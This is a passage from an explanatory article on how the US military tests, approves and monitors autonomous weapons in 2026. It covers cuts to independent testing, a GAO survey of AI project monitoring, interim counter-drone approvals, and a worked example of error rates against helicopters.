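At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the 2023 policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", Navy Times reported. He cited growing capabilities, the threat from adversaries and lessons from fighting Iran, and expected the policy to change more often in future. Senator Joni Ernst complained that the military was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the policy's drafters had not foreseen.

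On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). US Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was long enough to analyse the risks to American troops. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to trigger incidents.

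In July, Just Security still described the update as pending. The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December there was no public sign of a new text. The Pentagon may have finished one without publishing it, but for now the 2023 version is the only public statement of the rules.

The same memorandum ordered the development of standard methods for testing AI in national security within 120 days, and required that they go to White House officials before any publication. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, "under given conditions", which is also the principle behind the test sheet. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones the system was not intended for. A weapon could therefore be reliable in the desert but not robust, if its performance dropped elsewhere.

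### Fewer independent testers

The limits are only as trustworthy as the people who set them. In the United States, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judges major weapons independently of the officials who buy them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a large cut to the office, saying some of its work was redundant and non-essential.

*The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2025) puts the cut at 80% of the office's resources. According to a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, Hegseth cut the office's staff roughly in half and gave it seven days to carry out the change, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Both figures could be right, because one measures resources and the other measures staff.

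Schmidt and Guertin were the last two directors of DOT&E before the cut. They argue that independent tests have repeatedly exposed serious flaws that demonstrations and contractors' reports had missed. They expect automation to stretch the remaining testers' time eventually, but warn that cutting people before the tools are reliable could leave the Pentagon without the testers or the tools it needs. As former directors they are hardly neutral, but DOT&E also treated the effect of the cuts as an open question in a later account. It plans to study what expertise the wider testing workforce now lacks, and says measuring the risks of AI-enabled systems will take people skilled in software integration and data analysis.

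The former directors also concede that the old methods are too slow. *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, a longer paper by Schmidt, Guertin and Robert, describes drone programmes that went from concept to contract in as little as 110 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under older processes. It suggests letting validated evidence from developmental tests count towards operational findings earlier. That would save time, as long as the developmental conditions resemble those in which soldiers will use the weapon.

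A stopping rule works only if someone monitors the system after deployment, and a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report of 14 October 2026 suggests that monitoring is weak too. GAO surveyed ten officials, each involved in a different one of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, which carries an NPR report, six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some of the ten projects are surveillance or decision tools rather than weapons, and some are at an early stage, so the survey doesn't show how many autonomous weapons lack monitoring.

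The Pentagon division that manages education on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the understaffing and clarify who does what, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

### Reused results and interim approvals

ExecutiveGov reports that Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of 28 September requires officials to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals where tests point to low or manageable risk, without waiting for the longer paperwork to finish. According to the official announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, services may not review a system's safety twice for the same configuration and use unless a significant change has introduced a new danger. Existing rules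 on operational use stay in force.

Given a test sheet like the one above, officials could sensibly approve use in the desert now, with a stopping rule and an expiry date, and let the approval lapse unless the monitoring results are good. Sharing results also makes sense. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that a counter-drone task force will keep a common store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures.

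The danger is that officials will treat different cases as the same. Under the memorandum, they are to reuse test results for commanders who face the same threat, but the threat is only one of the operating conditions. The same small drone may approach a remote desert base and a base beside a city. The weapon may be about as likely to hit the drone at both bases, but the aircraft, birds and people it could hit by mistake would differ. Officials could treat the city base as a new use case and ask for more tests, but they would be under pressure to reuse the existing results.

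That pressure comes from how the memorandum handles refusals. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force. Under a corrected version dated 5 November, officials are to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. ExecutiveGov's account mentions no matching requirement for an official who approves a system on thin evidence. Such a rule could easily require the approver to sign a statement of which conditions the tests covered and which they left unknown.

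Project Agincourt, which Hegseth announced two days after signing the memorandum, relies even more on experience in the field. It is a one-year effort to bring the military's drone programmes under a new Autonomous Warfare Command. In a letter of 19 October, its leaders promised that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon buys in large numbers, MeriTalk reports. They also said that nobody would declare the new systems ready on paper. The letter gives no date for the start of operational testing. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a later memorandum sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial capability.

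Combat is the most realistic test, and it would probably have exposed the M85's high dud rate sooner than any firing range. But it mostly produces evidence about hits. If two drones compete for a contract and the one with more hits wins, it may simply have a lower decision threshold and so have made more attacks on false targets that nobody recorded. Combat results also come from one theatre at a time. Agincourt's leaders want each regional commander to choose a different mix of systems, which fits the idea of limiting use to tested conditions. But a drone that succeeded in the Pacific would still need evidence from Europe before a commander there could rely on it.

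### The costs of delay and of haste

Supporters of faster fielding have a serious argument, because soldiers and civilians die while officials wait for tests. In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Patriot is a good example of the risk of delay. If the Army had spent a year testing Patriot's new software in 1990, the system could not have engaged Iraq's modified missiles during the Gulf War. The War on the Rocks commentary, which is mostly about generative AI and is very critical of the Pentagon's capacity to test it, also calls the recent removal of bureaucratic barriers long overdue.

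Schmidt and Guertin reply that skipping tests can slow adoption. Commanders hesitate to rely on a weapon whose limits they don't know, so a system that reaches the unit early may go unused. This is plausible, but they offer no figures for it, and a commander under attack may instead use whatever is available and trust it too much.

In a hypothetical example, drones attack a base ten times a month. Its current guns stop five attacks and a new autonomous gun would stop eight, so each month of delay lets three more through. But 300 friendly helicopter flights also pass the base each month. If the gun ignored the helicopter in all 300 test passes, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean three attacks on helicopters a month. After 3,000 test passes without an error, the worst case falls to about one attack every three months.

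The commander can estimate the harm from delaying the gun's use by looking at the attacks that get through, but the harm from using it too soon is much harder to estimate without the tests that would be skipped. The base could start using the gun within limits before all 3,000 passes are complete. It could let the gun fire by itself during hours when no helicopters fly and require an operator's approval for each shot at other times. It could also test the software on every passing helicopter without firing the gun. At 300 flights a month, this would supply the missing passes in about nine months.
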